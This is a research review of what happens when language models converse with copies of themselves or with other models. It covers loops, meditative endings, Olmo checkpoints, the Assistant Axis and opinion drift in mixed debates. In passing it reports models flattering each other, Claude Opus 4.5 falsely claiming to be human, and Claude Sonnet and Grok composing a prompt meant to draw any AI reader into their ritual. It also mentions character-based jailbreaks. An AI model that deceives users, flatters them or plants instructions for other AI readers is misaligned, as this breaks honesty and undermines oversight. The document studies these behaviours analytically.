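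Vera Zúñiga's experiment shows, in a much simpler process, that where a process arrives doesn't determine whether it stays there. It used 17 models and started each from 96 random pairs of tokens. At every step, the model received only the last two tokens, and a program added whichever token was most likely to come next. All four sizes of Pythia and two of the three sizes of GPT-Neo arrived most often at the same token, a line break. These models were all trained on the same collection of text, The Pile. With Pythia, the line break led to another line break, so the process stayed there, but with GPT-Neo the process usually moved on.

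Vera Zúñiga suggests that the corpus determines where the paths go, and that something else about the network determines whether they stay there. The work shows that models can reach the same place but differ in their tendency to remain. This doesn't transfer directly to conversations, because the fixed points disappeared in four of the six models tested when the models could see 16 tokens instead of two.

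Why self-talk settles and where it settles can't be fully separated, because training can also change the strength of feedback. Xu and colleagues made artificial texts out of repeated sentences and trained their model to give each repetition a lower probability than the last. The model then repeated itself much less in ordinary writing. Post-training can therefore affect a as well as b in the equation.

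The corpus and training explanations overlap too. Alexander's hippie is a character from human writing that training happened to select. Ko and Geiping read nostalgebraist's essay in a similar way, to mean that without a human partner, the assistant drifts towards whichever version of its character training reinforced most. On that reading, the corpus supplies the characters and post-training selects among them. The explanations differ in how much the ending would change if developers altered only the corpus or only the post-training.

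### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions in at least four situations.

| | Corpus | Training | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, with no post-training | The ending follows the kind of text they start with | No assistant-like warmth or offers of help | They still settle, often into exact repetition |
| New generations | Gradual changes, similar across developers | Sudden changes when post-training changes | The subject may change, but conversations still settle |
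| Other languages | The ending follows each language's conventions | The same character and a similar ending | Conversations settle in every language |
| Other prompts | The ending changes with the kind of text the prompt resembles | The same manner on any subject | Early messages have lasting effects |

For base models, the best evidence comes from Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*. They had two base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, converse from each of 50 opening sentences taken from sources such as novels, news articles and scientific papers. Within 25 turns, 35 of the 50 exchanges had fallen into repetition. One began with train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended in a list of places: "I like to go to the local pharmacy", the local library, the local bank. Other exchanges drifted into code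 or numbers without settling.

Models can therefore get stuck without any post-training, as the feedback explanation predicts. The list of local shops doesn't resemble an assistant's gratitude, which fits the training explanation. But this isn't a fair test of the corpus explanation, because each model received only the other's latest output, at most 50 tokens long, with no indication that this was a conversation between AIs. A better test would give a base model the opening of such a conversation and have it write both sides. If it often reached bliss, human writing would be enough to explain the ending.

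*models have some pretty funny attractor states* suggests that self-talk may be so unlike the conversations in post-training that models fall back into "base model mode" and produce repeated patterns and gibberish. This could explain Grok's word salad, but it doesn't fit GPT-5.2, whose numbered plans are typical of an assistant.

The changes between generations favour the training explanation, because human writing probably didn't change enough in a year to move Claude away from consciousness and bliss. New models do learn from new text, though, including text by and about earlier models. The newer models still tended to settle, into single emoji or circular talk, so the change of subject doesn't count against the feedback explanation.

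The corpus and training explanations differ most clearly in what they predict for languages other than English. If self-talk follows the conventions of written conversation, copies talking in Japanese should say goodbye as Japanese speakers do, and endings might differ between languages as much as Wikipedia's main cycles do between its language editions. If the assistant's character determines the ending, it should be much the same in every language. The experiments described so far used English prompts, so they can't settle this.

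Vera Zúñiga tested a narrower idea about the corpus in several languages, an older theory that models get stuck on words that many other words lead to, much as a random walker spends most time at a hub. Among equally common tokens, the end point ranked at the 96th percentile on this measure in Japanese, but only at the 6th in Spanish and the 16th in Korean. The theory did no better in English. Common tokens attract these paths, but having many words lead to them seems to add little.

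The evidence on whether the opening prompt matters is mixed. GPT-5.2's copies discussed climbing and career plans in the same manner, which supports the training explanation, but DeepSeek reached bliss from "Hello!" and not from an arithmetic problem. In Vera Zúñiga's two-token process, adding nine tokens at the start changed whether a model had a dominant fixed point. Training that raised a model's score on an instruction-following test by 60.5 points did not. On that measure, the opening text mattered more than post-training, although an assistant's trained character can hardly show in a process that uses so little text.

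## Experiments that change the training or the prompt

Two finished models differ in their pretraining text, their post-training and much else, so comparing their self-talk can't show which difference matters. Olmo allows a cleaner comparison because its makers publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved at successive points in training. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* reports self-talk at several of these checkpoints.

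### One model at successive stages

Aryaj and colleagues used versions of Olmo with 32 billion parameters and ran five conversations per checkpoint, one from each of their seed prompts. The checkpoints come from two lines of training. Think models learn to write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. (The researchers removed the reasoning from the Think models' messages.)

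At step 1000 of supervised fine-tuning, copies of the Think model repeated bullet points about being a helpful assistant, followed by ever longer chains of postscripts. By step 6000 they discussed actual topics, but all five conversations ended with the copies sending the same paragraphs back and forth word for word.

The Instruct model also looped after fine-tuning, within 2 to 11 turns. In one loop, one copy explained that it had no personal desires and the other thanked it for its understanding. After preference training, the model produced a programming tutorial, ideas for a festival about artificial general intelligence and a fantasy story whose plot kept advancing.

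The last stage was reinforcement learning. Its checkpoints at steps 50 and 500 produced the richest conversations, on physics, gene editing and glowing squid. By step 2300, four of the five conversations had shrunk to meditative fragments such as "(Just being. Together.)". The released Think model's results were more mixed. Two of its five conversations ended meditatively, and one was still making progress on the Fermi paradox.

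Five conversations are enough to detect only a very large change. If all five loop at one checkpoint and none do at another, chance is an unlikely explanation, since it would produce that result about once in 126 tries. But chance could easily explain the drop from four meditative endings to two. With six such endings among ten conversations, it would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

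A reader of the post did a rough check by compressing the transcript files. Repetitive text compresses better, so a higher compression ratio suggests more repetition. Some checkpoints had several files.

| Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion parameters | Compression ratio of each file |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, step 1000 | 17, 24, 43, 54 |
| Fine-tuning, step 3000 | 28, 30 |
| Fine-tuning, step 6000 | 23, 35, 40 |
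| Fine-tuning, step 9000 | 35, 36 |
| Fine-tuning, step 10,790 | 21, 30 |
| After preference training | 16 |
| Reinforcement learning, steps 100, 400 and 750 | 15, 15, 17 |

Repetition falls after fine-tuning. OLMo 2, an older version, follows the same order, with ratios of 20, 17 and 15 after the three stages. However, the ratios for files from a single checkpoint range from 17 to 54, perhaps because the settings differed. Aryaj and colleagues describe step 6000 as the low point of fine-tuning, but these ratios don't support that.

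### Why preference training might break a loop

Each stage changes both the training method and the data, so we can't tell from the checkpoints alone which of them ended the loops. The method seems unlikely to have done so, because preference training usually makes a model's answers more alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They had each checkpoint answer the same prompt 16 times and used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the average change over 15 tasks, as a share of the variety in the base model's answers.

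| | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

Preference training made the Instruct model's answers less varied but the larger Instruct model's conversations more varied. Both measurements can be right, because a model could open every conversation in nearly the same way and still produce something new in its tenth message.

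The data are a more likely cause. Karouzos and colleagues note that the preference data for the Instruct line added multi-turn conversations, and the Olmo 3 data include the 5,000 examples labelled "self talk". Many of the preference pairs also rank a large model's answer above a small model's. If the small model repeated itself more often, this stage would have taught Olmo to avoid repetition. Because the data are public, a researcher could repeat the stage without the multi-turn pairs and see whether the loops come back.

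The meditative endings are harder to trace to the data. Reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a rule could check, which wouldn't directly encourage writing about waiting and breathing. But Karouzos and colleagues mention that this stage has no penalty for moving away from the earlier model, so habits that don't affect the reward can drift. The endings could be a side effect of this. Olmo's makers also released models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and self-talk by those models would show whether the skipped stages matter.

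Some changes to a model make little difference to how its conversations end up. *What happens when we remove safety-conscious refusal tendencies from a model* found that a Gemma model fell into the same sort of farewell loop with or without its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

### Do models fall back to base-model behavior?

Aryaj's theory that self-talk returns a model to base-model habits is based mainly on Olmo, which repeated single words and phrases most at the start of fine-tuning, when it was still close to the base model. Aryaj also took the compression ratios as a sign that models with less post-training repeat themselves more.

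Some of those ratios rise where the theory predicts a fall. The reader's list includes six fine-tuning checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Think model, from step 1,000 to step 43,000. Their ratios, in order, are 22, 25, 39, 31, 57 and 46, so repetition roughly doubled as the model moved further from its base version. These figures are rough because there is only one file per checkpoint. The list doesn't include the base model, which would have been the most useful comparison.

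*minimal prompt induction of self talk in base llms* describes a small pilot in which a program fed the base version of Llama 3 8B its own output, about 20 times per condition. With an empty prompt or a single word, the model produced unstructured repetition. When the text began with "You are a helpful assistant", it repeated that sentence and later wrote "I will fire my entire staff." After "User: Hello", it wrote grammatical nonsense about cars and lawyers.

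The author detected roles and goals by searching for set phrases, and stray text from the software got into some of the control runs. The results still agree with those of Maiti and colleagues, whose two base models ended up listing local shops. Base models readily repeat themselves, but they don't keep thanking each other for their understanding. The fine-tuned Olmo loops therefore repeat like a base model's, but their content came from post-training.

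Questionnaire results support the theory more indirectly. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B a questionnaire about the world. The base model rated the world about as good, safe and alive as people do, while the post-trained model's ratings were clearly lower. In other models, self-talk moved such ratings back up towards the human range, as we would expect if it loosened the effects of post-training. But a long, friendly transcript might raise anyone's ratings, so this is weak support.

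### Drifting away from the assistant

A model can also stop acting like an assistant without losing its ability to hold a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure this change from inside the model. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each.

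While a model writes, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these over the model's answers in each role, and separately over its ordinary answers. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average across roles to the average for ordinary answers. A reply's position along this axis measures how close the model is to its usual character.

Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The three models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept a model near the assistant end, while pressing it to reflect on its own workings or describe its experience moved it away.

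Two copies with no task often question each other about these things. That may be why DeepSeek's copies reached bliss after "Hello!" but not after an arithmetic problem. It may also explain why GPT-5.2's conversations stay practical, since its copies keep sending each other small, well-defined requests. The explanation for GPT-5.2 is a guess, because outside researchers can't inspect its activations.

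The axis may also explain why the drift so often turns spiritual. When the researchers pushed the activations far from the assistant end, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, poetic prose. The researchers then pushed two base models towards the assistant end and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The base models mentioned supportive jobs, such as therapist or consultant, more often and spiritual or religious purposes less often. So the contrast between helpers and mystics was present before post-training, which mainly places the model at the helpers' end.

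The researchers could also predict much of a reply's position from the latest user message alone. That message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In self-talk, the latest user message comes from the other copy, so a copy that has drifted could make the other drift too. The feedback explanation depends on a link of this kind, but it also depends on each reply adding something to the message before it, which these figures don't show.

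Lu and colleagues didn't connect two copies of a model, but Ko and Geiping cite earlier work that did, in which Llama 2 70B drifted from its assigned character within eight rounds. Lu and colleagues can also limit a model's drift by preventing its activations from falling below a typical assistant level. Against prompts that use a character to obtain harmful answers, this removed nearly 60 per cent of the harmful answers without making the models less capable. The method also allows a direct test of bliss. If two copies of a model normally reach bliss but don't when their drift is limited this way, the drift is one of the causes.

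### Forbidding the usual ending

Changing the prompt takes far fewer resources than changing the training. Aryaj and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a system prompt that prohibited nine activities, including designing frameworks, numbering versions, writing code and making decision trees. The prompt ended with a request for a natural conversation.

The copies began by discussing people who are busy but not satisfied. By turn 22, one copy was asking the other to choose two words from fixed lists so that it could assign a ten-minute task. The final message was a set of rules for writing a rough paragraph, including a list of words to avoid.

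The prohibitions delayed the usual ending but didn't prevent it, at least in this conversation. The system prompt stays in the input throughout, but its share of the input shrinks as the conversation grows. The prohibitions may also have backfired, since they included words such as "protocol" and "framework" in the input from the start. A useful control would be to forbid GPT-5.2 something it never does, such as writing prayers, and check whether the planning then returns sooner or later.

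The researchers also combined the prohibitions with an instruction to talk about climbing. In three runs, the copies stayed on the subject and analysed falls as chains of cause and effect, in which the body starts to swing, the feet lose their grip and the hand gives out. Aryaj sees the same precision here as in the procedures GPT-5.2 designs. A friend who knows about climbing thought the copies sounded like people who had read a lot about it but never done it.

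The subject clearly follows the prompt, but it is less clear that the style is specific to GPT-5.2. Climbers also discuss technique this way, and aryaj knew what to look for. The evidence would be stronger if climbers who didn't know about GPT-5.2's tendency to focus on procedures could tell its conversations from those of other models.

### Giving one copy the part of a user

Aryaj and colleagues had Grok and Claude each talk to a copy of itself, with one copy told to act as a user. This should help if conversations end strangely because there is no user. Grok's "user" played someone bored at work who wanted help with a spreadsheet, but several turns later the copies were writing in capital letters about fantasy football, video-game bosses and beer. Claude's "user" said goodbye, thanked the assistant, exchanged hearts with it and eventually described closing the laptop, but the messages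 continued.

Neither conversation had a real user, who would have brought a real problem and eventually left. The copy playing the user also had the same habits as its partner. The runs therefore show that the role alone isn't enough, but they don't show what a real person would change.

Giving one copy of a model a different character can change how a conversation ends. One reader ran about 30 conversations between copies of GPT-4o, with slightly different open-ended prompts, and most ended in repeated bullet points about technology. Another reader gave one copy a "spiral persona", a mystical character that GPT-4o sometimes takes on, and gave the other copy no character. Both copies were soon writing about breath, stillness and sanctuary. According to this reader, such personas rarely appear in ordinary tests, but conversations that start with one reliably end this way. GPT-4o conversations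 therefore seem to have at least two possible endings, depending on how they start.

### Which prompt did Claude Opus 4.5 have?

Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than other models, but one reader doubted that it had the stated system prompt. The reader also pointed out that the published code contains a second system prompt, which was switched off.

Aryaj's reply doesn't address this question, but it contains a clue. Aryaj had continued one of the conversations and asked the model whether it had been human all along. The model said it had, and added that "the setup described it as a conversation between two AI instances". The prompt "You are a helpful assistant" doesn't mention such a conversation. The model's account isn't reliable, since it falsely claimed to be human in the same answer. But until someone repeats the runs with a known prompt, we can't tell whether the model or the prompt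 made Opus 4.5 less likely to get stuck.

### Temperature, memory and language

Raising the temperature may do little to break a loop once a model has been fine-tuned. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) tested the effect of temperature on Qwen3-8B playing games. Raising it from 0.8 to 1.3 increased the variety of the base model's moves by 0.48 on the paper's scale, but the variety of the fine-tuned model's moves by only about 0.06. If conversation works the same way, the loops in the fine-tuned Olmo would continue even at considerably higher temperatures.

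How much text the model can see also matters. A reader of aryaj's post fed SmolLM, a very small model, its own output for 100,000 tokens at a time, varying the temperature and the amount of text it could see. At temperature 0.5, the model kept escaping from loops when it could see only the last 64 tokens. With 128 tokens, it stayed at an intermediate level of repetition for about 45,000 steps and then became more repetitive. With 256, it was repeating itself almost perfectly by step 15,000 and never recovered. This fits the idea that a loop is harder to escape when the model can see more copies of it. However, in Vera Zúñiga's experiments, going from two visible tokens to 16 often removed fixed points.

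Nobody seems to have published the same self-talk experiment in several languages, so one of the clearest differences between the corpus and training explanations remains untested.

### Scoring the three explanations

| Result | Corpus | Training | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo's loops largely end after preference training | Not enough alone, since the pretraining text is the same | Supports it | Fits if training weakened the feedback |
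| Meditative endings appear during reinforcement learning | Could supply the style | Fits only as a side effect | Little bearing |
| Models write mystical prose when pushed away from the assistant end | Supports it | Supports it, as post-training sets the starting point | Little bearing |
| GPT-5.2 returns to planning despite the prohibitions | Little bearing | Supports it | Little bearing |
| A mystical partner changes GPT-4o's ending | Little bearing | Counts against a single trained ending | Supports it |

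The training explanation fits the results best, but only in a broader form. The original version, that self-talk ends in whatever way post-training rewarded, doesn't account for Olmo's meditative fragments. Post-training evidently changes endings in ways that nobody rewarded or intended.

No one has tested the corpus explanation in a comparable way. That would require pretraining two models on different text, for instance with and without stories about AI, and then giving both the same post-training. This would be expensive with a large model but feasible with a small one.

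### The missing disturbance test

If an ending is an attractor, a settled conversation should return to it after a disturbance. Nobody seems to have tested this properly with two copies of a chatbot. Maiti and colleagues list outside intervention among the ideas they didn't try.

The closest test is a simulation of several interacting agents. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) added unrelated passages to the agents' prompts about every 30 rounds, over 200 rounds. Each passage briefly shifted the discussion, which soon became as uniform as before. The simulation was run only three times with these passages. The passages also never entered the agents' stored memory, which still held the earlier discussion and could have drawn them back to it.

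In *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), a base model continued a story from a single sentence, and at set intervals the program inserted a change of subject into the text as though the model had written it. In one run, the model had got stuck on whether there were twenty-one or twenty-two of something. After the interruption, it wrote about an old woman at a window with her cat. The interruptions raised ratings of how surprising and connected the writing was, but those ratings don't measure whether a text drifts back to its old loop.

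Lopez-Sola and colleagues have done half of the test with chatbots. After a dialogue ended, they asked the models unrelated questions, and most of the models answered them. They did not then let the two copies resume their conversation.

A full test would start with a model whose usual ending is known. A researcher could run 100 conversations until each had spent ten turns in that ending, then send one copy a user's message about something else, such as how to mend a bicycle tyre. The copies would then continue for another 50 turns. Some conversations should receive no extra message, because copies may leave an ending on their own. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* similarly allows for chance, and distinguishes a brief switch from a lasting escape.

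The old transcript alone could cause a quick return, so the researcher should replace it in another group of conversations with an equally long one about tyres. Suppose copies that keep the old transcript return to their ending within three turns, while copies with the new one take 20. The transcript is then the main cause of the quick return, as the feedback explanation predicts. If both groups return equally fast, the cause is the model itself.

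The results on the Assistant Axis suggest another possibility. If the latest message largely determines how a model behaves, one practical question about a tyre could make both copies act like ordinary assistants again, but only while they still had the tyre to discuss.

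## Conversations between two different models

When a model talks to a different model instead of a copy of itself, every message it receives comes from a partner with different habits. The conversation should still end the way the model's conversations with itself do if that ending depends only on its own training, but it should end differently if the ending depends on a partner that responds with the same habits.

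Ko and Geiping made the most detailed measurements of this. They used seven models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Grok 4.1, and one each from the Gemini, Qwen and Nvidia Nemotron families. The models debated 20 topics, including school uniforms, zoos, the death penalty and Pokémon Go, for 20 turns each. As a baseline, every model debated a copy of itself. Six of the models also debated one another, and the seventh, GPT-4.1 nano, debated only one other model, GPT-4o mini.

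The system prompt put both speakers in "a vibrant online discussion forum" and told one that it believed the case for the proposal and the other that it believed the case against. Assigning sides gave the debate a goal. The runs with neutral discussants, described earlier, suggest that the assigned sides don't cause different models to settle into different states. But in those runs each model talked only to itself, so nobody knows whether mixed pairs without assigned sides would affect each other in the same way.

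The assignment's influence faded as the conversations went on. A language model scored each message for agreement with the previous one, from −1 to 1, and the average rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three. Two copies of Claude Haiku that were supposed to debate New Year's resolutions ended up discussing their own conversation, and one wrote that it needed to "gently interrupt this pattern".

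### Does each model have its own place to end?

Ko and Geiping turned every message into an embedding of 384 numbers. They then subtracted the average embedding for its topic from each one, so that messages about zoos and corporate tax wouldn't be far apart just because their subjects differed. They treated the last message of each conversation as its ending.

Their main measure of whether a model has its own end region is called basin separation:

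S = (average squared distance from the model's endings to those of the nearest other model) / (average squared distance from the model's endings to their own centre)

The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini. The score can't be lower than 1, because the top of the fraction equals the bottom plus the other model's average squared distance from the same centre. Two models whose endings were spread over exactly the same region would both score 2, so a score above 1 doesn't show that a model's region is separate from its nearest neighbour's, although Ko and Geiping interpret it that way. Four of the eight scored models were below 2. (The eighth was Claude Opus 4.5, which only talked to itself, for ten turns.) A score below 2 doesn't prove that the regions overlap either, since a wide region beside a narrow one gets a low score even if they are separate.

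A better test, the silhouette score, compares each ending's distance from the same model's other endings with its distance from the endings of the nearest other model. The score, which can range from −1 to 1, was only 0.07 on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, but shuffling the model labels 1,000 times almost never produced one as high. The models therefore have characteristic endings, though these overlap a lot.

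Ko and Geiping also conclude that where a conversation ends up depends more on the model than on the topic. The embedding comparison isn't a fair test of this, because first subtracting each topic's average removes most of the difference between topics.

It is also unclear how many of the conversations had settled by turn 20, when the script stopped them. On average, they were still moving away from their opening subject. The GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models reused most of their wording from one turn to the next, with overlaps of 0.67 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 is identical. For Grok and Claude, the overlap was only about 0.2. The "ending" is therefore close to a loop for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, but is only the twentieth turn for Grok and Claude.

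### How much closer mixed pairs end

For one topic, let s_A and s_B be the endings of models A and B when each talks to itself, and m_A and m_B their endings when they talk to each other. Pair contraction is the share of the distance between them that disappears:

C = 1 − |m_A − m_B| / |s_A − s_B|

If the two models end exactly as far apart as they would have done in self-talk, C is zero. The average was 23.6 per cent. These are some of the pairs, with the range that the data support for each:

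| Pair | Closer by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano | 68.0% | 63.5 to 72.2 |
| GPT-4o mini and Gemini | 52.7% | 45.6 to 58.4 |
| Gemini and Claude Haiku | 36.6% | 29.4 to 42.7 |
| Qwen and Claude Haiku | 26.9% | 22.2 to 31.6 |
| Nemotron and Claude Haiku | 4.0% | −5.5 to 16.8 |
| Grok and Gemini | −1.3% | −11.9 to 9.0 |

The two models that came closest together are both from OpenAI. Grok never ended more than 12 per cent closer to any partner. The Grok and Qwen pair appears twice in the results, with similar figures (9.0 and 11.7 per cent). A different embedding model gave a similar ranking, with the same pairs at the top and bottom.

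Averaging each model's endings over all topics before measuring the distance gives 44.0 per cent instead of 23.6 per cent. The averaging cancels out the peculiarities of single conversations, so the higher figure describes how far the models' typical endings approach each other. Ko and Geiping prefer the lower figure, which describes individual conversations.

Even the lower figure may overstate how much the models influence each other's habits. The last two messages of a mixed conversation are usually about the same topic, while the two self-talk endings come from separate conversations whose topics can diverge over 20 turns, so we would expect some contraction from this alone. To correct for it, researchers could measure how much closer together two copies of a model end up in one conversation than in two separate ones.

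### Who moves towards whom

Two endings can come closer because both models move or because only one does. Ko and Geiping therefore drew a straight line from each model's self-talk ending to its partner's, and measured how far along it the model had moved:

pull on A = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

A pull of 0 means that A ended where it does in self-talk, and a pull of 1 means that it ended where its partner does in self-talk. The table also shows how much each model's endings varied in self-talk.

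| Model | Average pull | Spread of self-talk endings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.266 | 0.300 |
| Qwen | 0.357 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | 0.143 |
| Grok | 0.517 | 0.312 |
| Gemini | 0.540 | 0.072 |
| Nemotron | 0.588 | 0.375 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | 0.384 |

Claude Haiku moved least, and its partners usually moved a long way towards it. The difference against Qwen was only 0.04, which could easily be chance, though Ko and Geiping write that Claude Haiku dominated all its partners. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, but this is based on its conversations with a single partner.

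Some of this pull would appear even if the partners had no influence, because the line starts where a single self-talk conversation ended, and a rerun wouldn't end in quite the same place. Suppose a model usually ends at the point (0, 0) on a map, but its one self-talk run happened to end at (0, 2), and its partner's run ended at (4, 0). If the model returns to its usual (0, 0) in the mixed conversation, the formula gives a pull of 0.2, although the partner had no influence.

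This effect should be largest for models whose endings vary most, which may partly explain why Nemotron and GPT-4.1 nano look so easy to move. It can't explain why Claude Haiku moved least, since Haiku's endings vary a good deal, or why Gemini moved more than most despite having the least varied endings. Those two findings are therefore the most trustworthy in the table.

Six of the models were each paired with the other five, and the results fit a single order that Ko and Geiping don't mention: Claude Haiku, Qwen, GPT-4o mini, Gemini, Grok, Nemotron. In each of the 15 pairs, the model later in this list moved further. If each result were a coin toss, all 15 would fit some single order only about 2 per cent of the time. Four of the differences are too small to be sure of. Variation between runs could also produce a consistent order, but that order would put Gemini first and Haiku fourth.

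### The feedback equation with two different models

The equation used earlier to show how a slight leaning can compound extends easily to a mixed pair. This is again only an illustration with invented numbers. Let x be the level of some trait in A's messages and y its level in B's. Each model carries over a share a of what its partner sent and adds an amount b of its own:

x′ = a_A y + b_A

y′ = a_B x + b_B

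Suppose A has a = 0.5 and b = 1, and B has a = 0.9 and b = 0. Two copies of A settle at 2, and two copies of B settle at 0. When A talks to B, A's level x and B's level y settle where x = 0.5y + 1 and y = 0.9x, so x is about 1.82 and y is about 1.64. A has moved 9 per cent of the way towards B's usual level, and B has moved 82 per cent of the way towards A's, because the model that responds more to its partner moves further.

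In general, the pull on A is a_A(1 − a_B)/(1 − a_A a_B), and swapping the letters gives the pull on B. Because b doesn't appear in this formula, only the models' responsiveness, a, determines which one gives way, though their own leanings, b, still affect where the pair ends up. Since each model has one value of a, the equation also predicts that models fall into a single order, as the six in the debates did.

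If both partners are responsive, even a small leaning in one of them grows. With b = 0.1 for A and 0 for B, A settles at 0.13 if both have a = 0.5, but at 1.03 if both have a = 0.95. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect in simulated groups of agents. Agents that only averaged one another's opinions amplified a model's slight distortion into a confident, wrong consensus, while agents anchored to their first opinion mostly avoided this.

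In the example with A and B, the gap between the two models shrinks by 91 per cent. In the debates, the average pull over all the pairs is about 0.46, so two models together also close about 91 per cent of the gap, measured along the line between their two self-talk endings. The match with the example is a coincidence, and variation between runs inflates the debate figure. But the models' final messages were only 23.6 per cent closer. Almost all of the remaining distance was sideways to that line, in directions that the equation leaves out.

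### Movement off the line

Ko and Geiping call this sideways movement off-axis drift. They take the part of a model's shift that the pull doesn't account for and divide its length by the distance between the two self-talk endings:

drift of A = |(m_A − s_A) − pull × (s_B − s_A)| / |s_B − s_A|

On average, a model moved sideways by 0.82 times the distance between its own usual ending and its partner's. A mixed pair therefore doesn't just settle somewhere between its two usual endings.

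However, most of this drift is not due to the partner. For comparison, Ko and Geiping replaced each mixed ending with the same model's self-talk ending on another topic, and the average drift was still 0.75. Drift in the mixed conversations was only 0.07 higher, though this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The partner's effect may be larger than 0.07, since endings on different topics probably differ more than endings from two runs on the same topic.

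The excess was 0.19 for Gemini, 0.12 for GPT-4o mini and 0.11 for Qwen. It was close to zero for Claude Haiku, Grok and Nemotron, and GPT-4.1 nano drifted less than expected from its own variety. So talking to a partner seems to move some models outside their ordinary range, but not others.

### Which habits pass between models

To see what these movements look like in the text, Ko and Geiping had a language model score each message for habits such as flattery, rebuttal and commenting on the conversation itself. They then compared each model's scores when it talked to a given partner with its scores when it talked to itself.

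Claude Haiku often comments on the conversation itself. Its score for this in self-talk was 0.33, compared with 0.12 for Qwen, and its partners' scores rose by 0.15 on average. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two models had tested their agreement or only reinforced it. Gemini called this "a critical metacognitive insight" and began to analyse the conversation too. Haiku's partners also picked up its use of bold type, its references to being an AI and its ways of ending a conversation.

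Flattery spread most from Gemini, Qwen and GPT-4o mini. When Gemini and GPT-4o mini debated school uniforms, they ended up praising each other's thoughtfulness in nearly the same words every turn. Gemini moved easily towards its partners overall, but it passed on more flattery than any other model. A single value of *a* for each model is therefore too simple, because a model can follow its partner in one habit and lead in another.

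Some of these changes are reactions to the partner rather than imitation of it. Grok's partners scored 0.28 points lower on agreement than they did in self-talk, on the scale from −1 to 1. They may have become more argumentative, but Grok also gave them more to disagree with.

Habits may pass between models so easily partly because each model receives its partner's messages as user messages. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) studied real conversations with ChatGPT in eight languages. ChatGPT adapted to its users' style far more than people adapt to each other, while the users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as they would to another person. In a mixed pair, both models may adapt as strongly as ChatGPT did. But the tendency must be weaker in some models, or Grok would have ended much closer to its partners.

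### Opinions follow a different pattern

After every turn, each model in the debates rated six statements about the topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). If habits and opinions changed together, pairs whose messages became similar should also have come to agree.

Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move towards neutral answers, whichever side they started on. Some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal ended up supporting it. Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout, even in conversations where its messages came to resemble its partner's. When models talked to themselves without assigned sides, each settled at its own level, with Grok on the supportive side and Claude Haiku slightly below neutral. Their opinions didn't move to extremes there either.

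Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, fitted an equation much like the one above to conversations between two agents, apparently copies of the same model. The agents discussed 12 statements, such as "Pizza is better than sushi", for five rounds. In the equation, an agent's opinion x_i shifts each round by

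α(x_j − x_i) + β(d − x_i)

Here x_j is the partner's opinion, d is the opinion the model tends towards on that topic, and α and β are the strengths of the two pulls. The full version lets both strengths fade over time, and includes tendencies to agree with any statement and to stick to the first opinion expressed.

Most of the six models were pulled more strongly towards their own default than towards their partner. Most of the movement happened in the first round or two. The agents' opinions moved closer together with every model except Grok, which was also stubborn in Ko and Geiping's debates. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) found that the default matters in larger networks too, where including it reduced the error of such equations by up to 88 per cent.

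Brockers and colleagues also trained versions of one model, Mixtral, on Telegram messages expressing different opinions about climate change. The opinion the agents converged on moved toward the opinions in the training messages. This is direct evidence for the training explanation, at least for opinions, because only the added training differed between versions.

### An ending that neither model reached alone

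The debates provide little evidence of what a mixed pair does without a task. The best-known example of this is an open-ended conversation between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, described in *models have some pretty funny attractor states*.

Sonnet asked Grok to describe a colour it had never seen, and suggested one that stood for mutual recognition. Grok named it "synchroil". The two models wrote a five-clause covenant to honour the colour and performed a "rite of encoding". They also wrote a prompt meant to draw any AI that read the transcript into the ritual. Sonnet then warned that they were probably repeating and amplifying their own output, and proposed ending the conversation. Grok agreed, still in the language of the ritual. In their last messages, they sent each other a wave emoji and the words "Synchroil rests."

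Neither model is known to have done this when talking to itself. Grok's conversations with itself turned into word salad, and Sonnet's sometimes turned spiritual, but without invented colours or covenants. The ending is less unusual, since many self-talk conversations also shrink to a short message that both sides repeat. This is also only one conversation, and two copies of Sonnet might invent something just as odd if run often enough.

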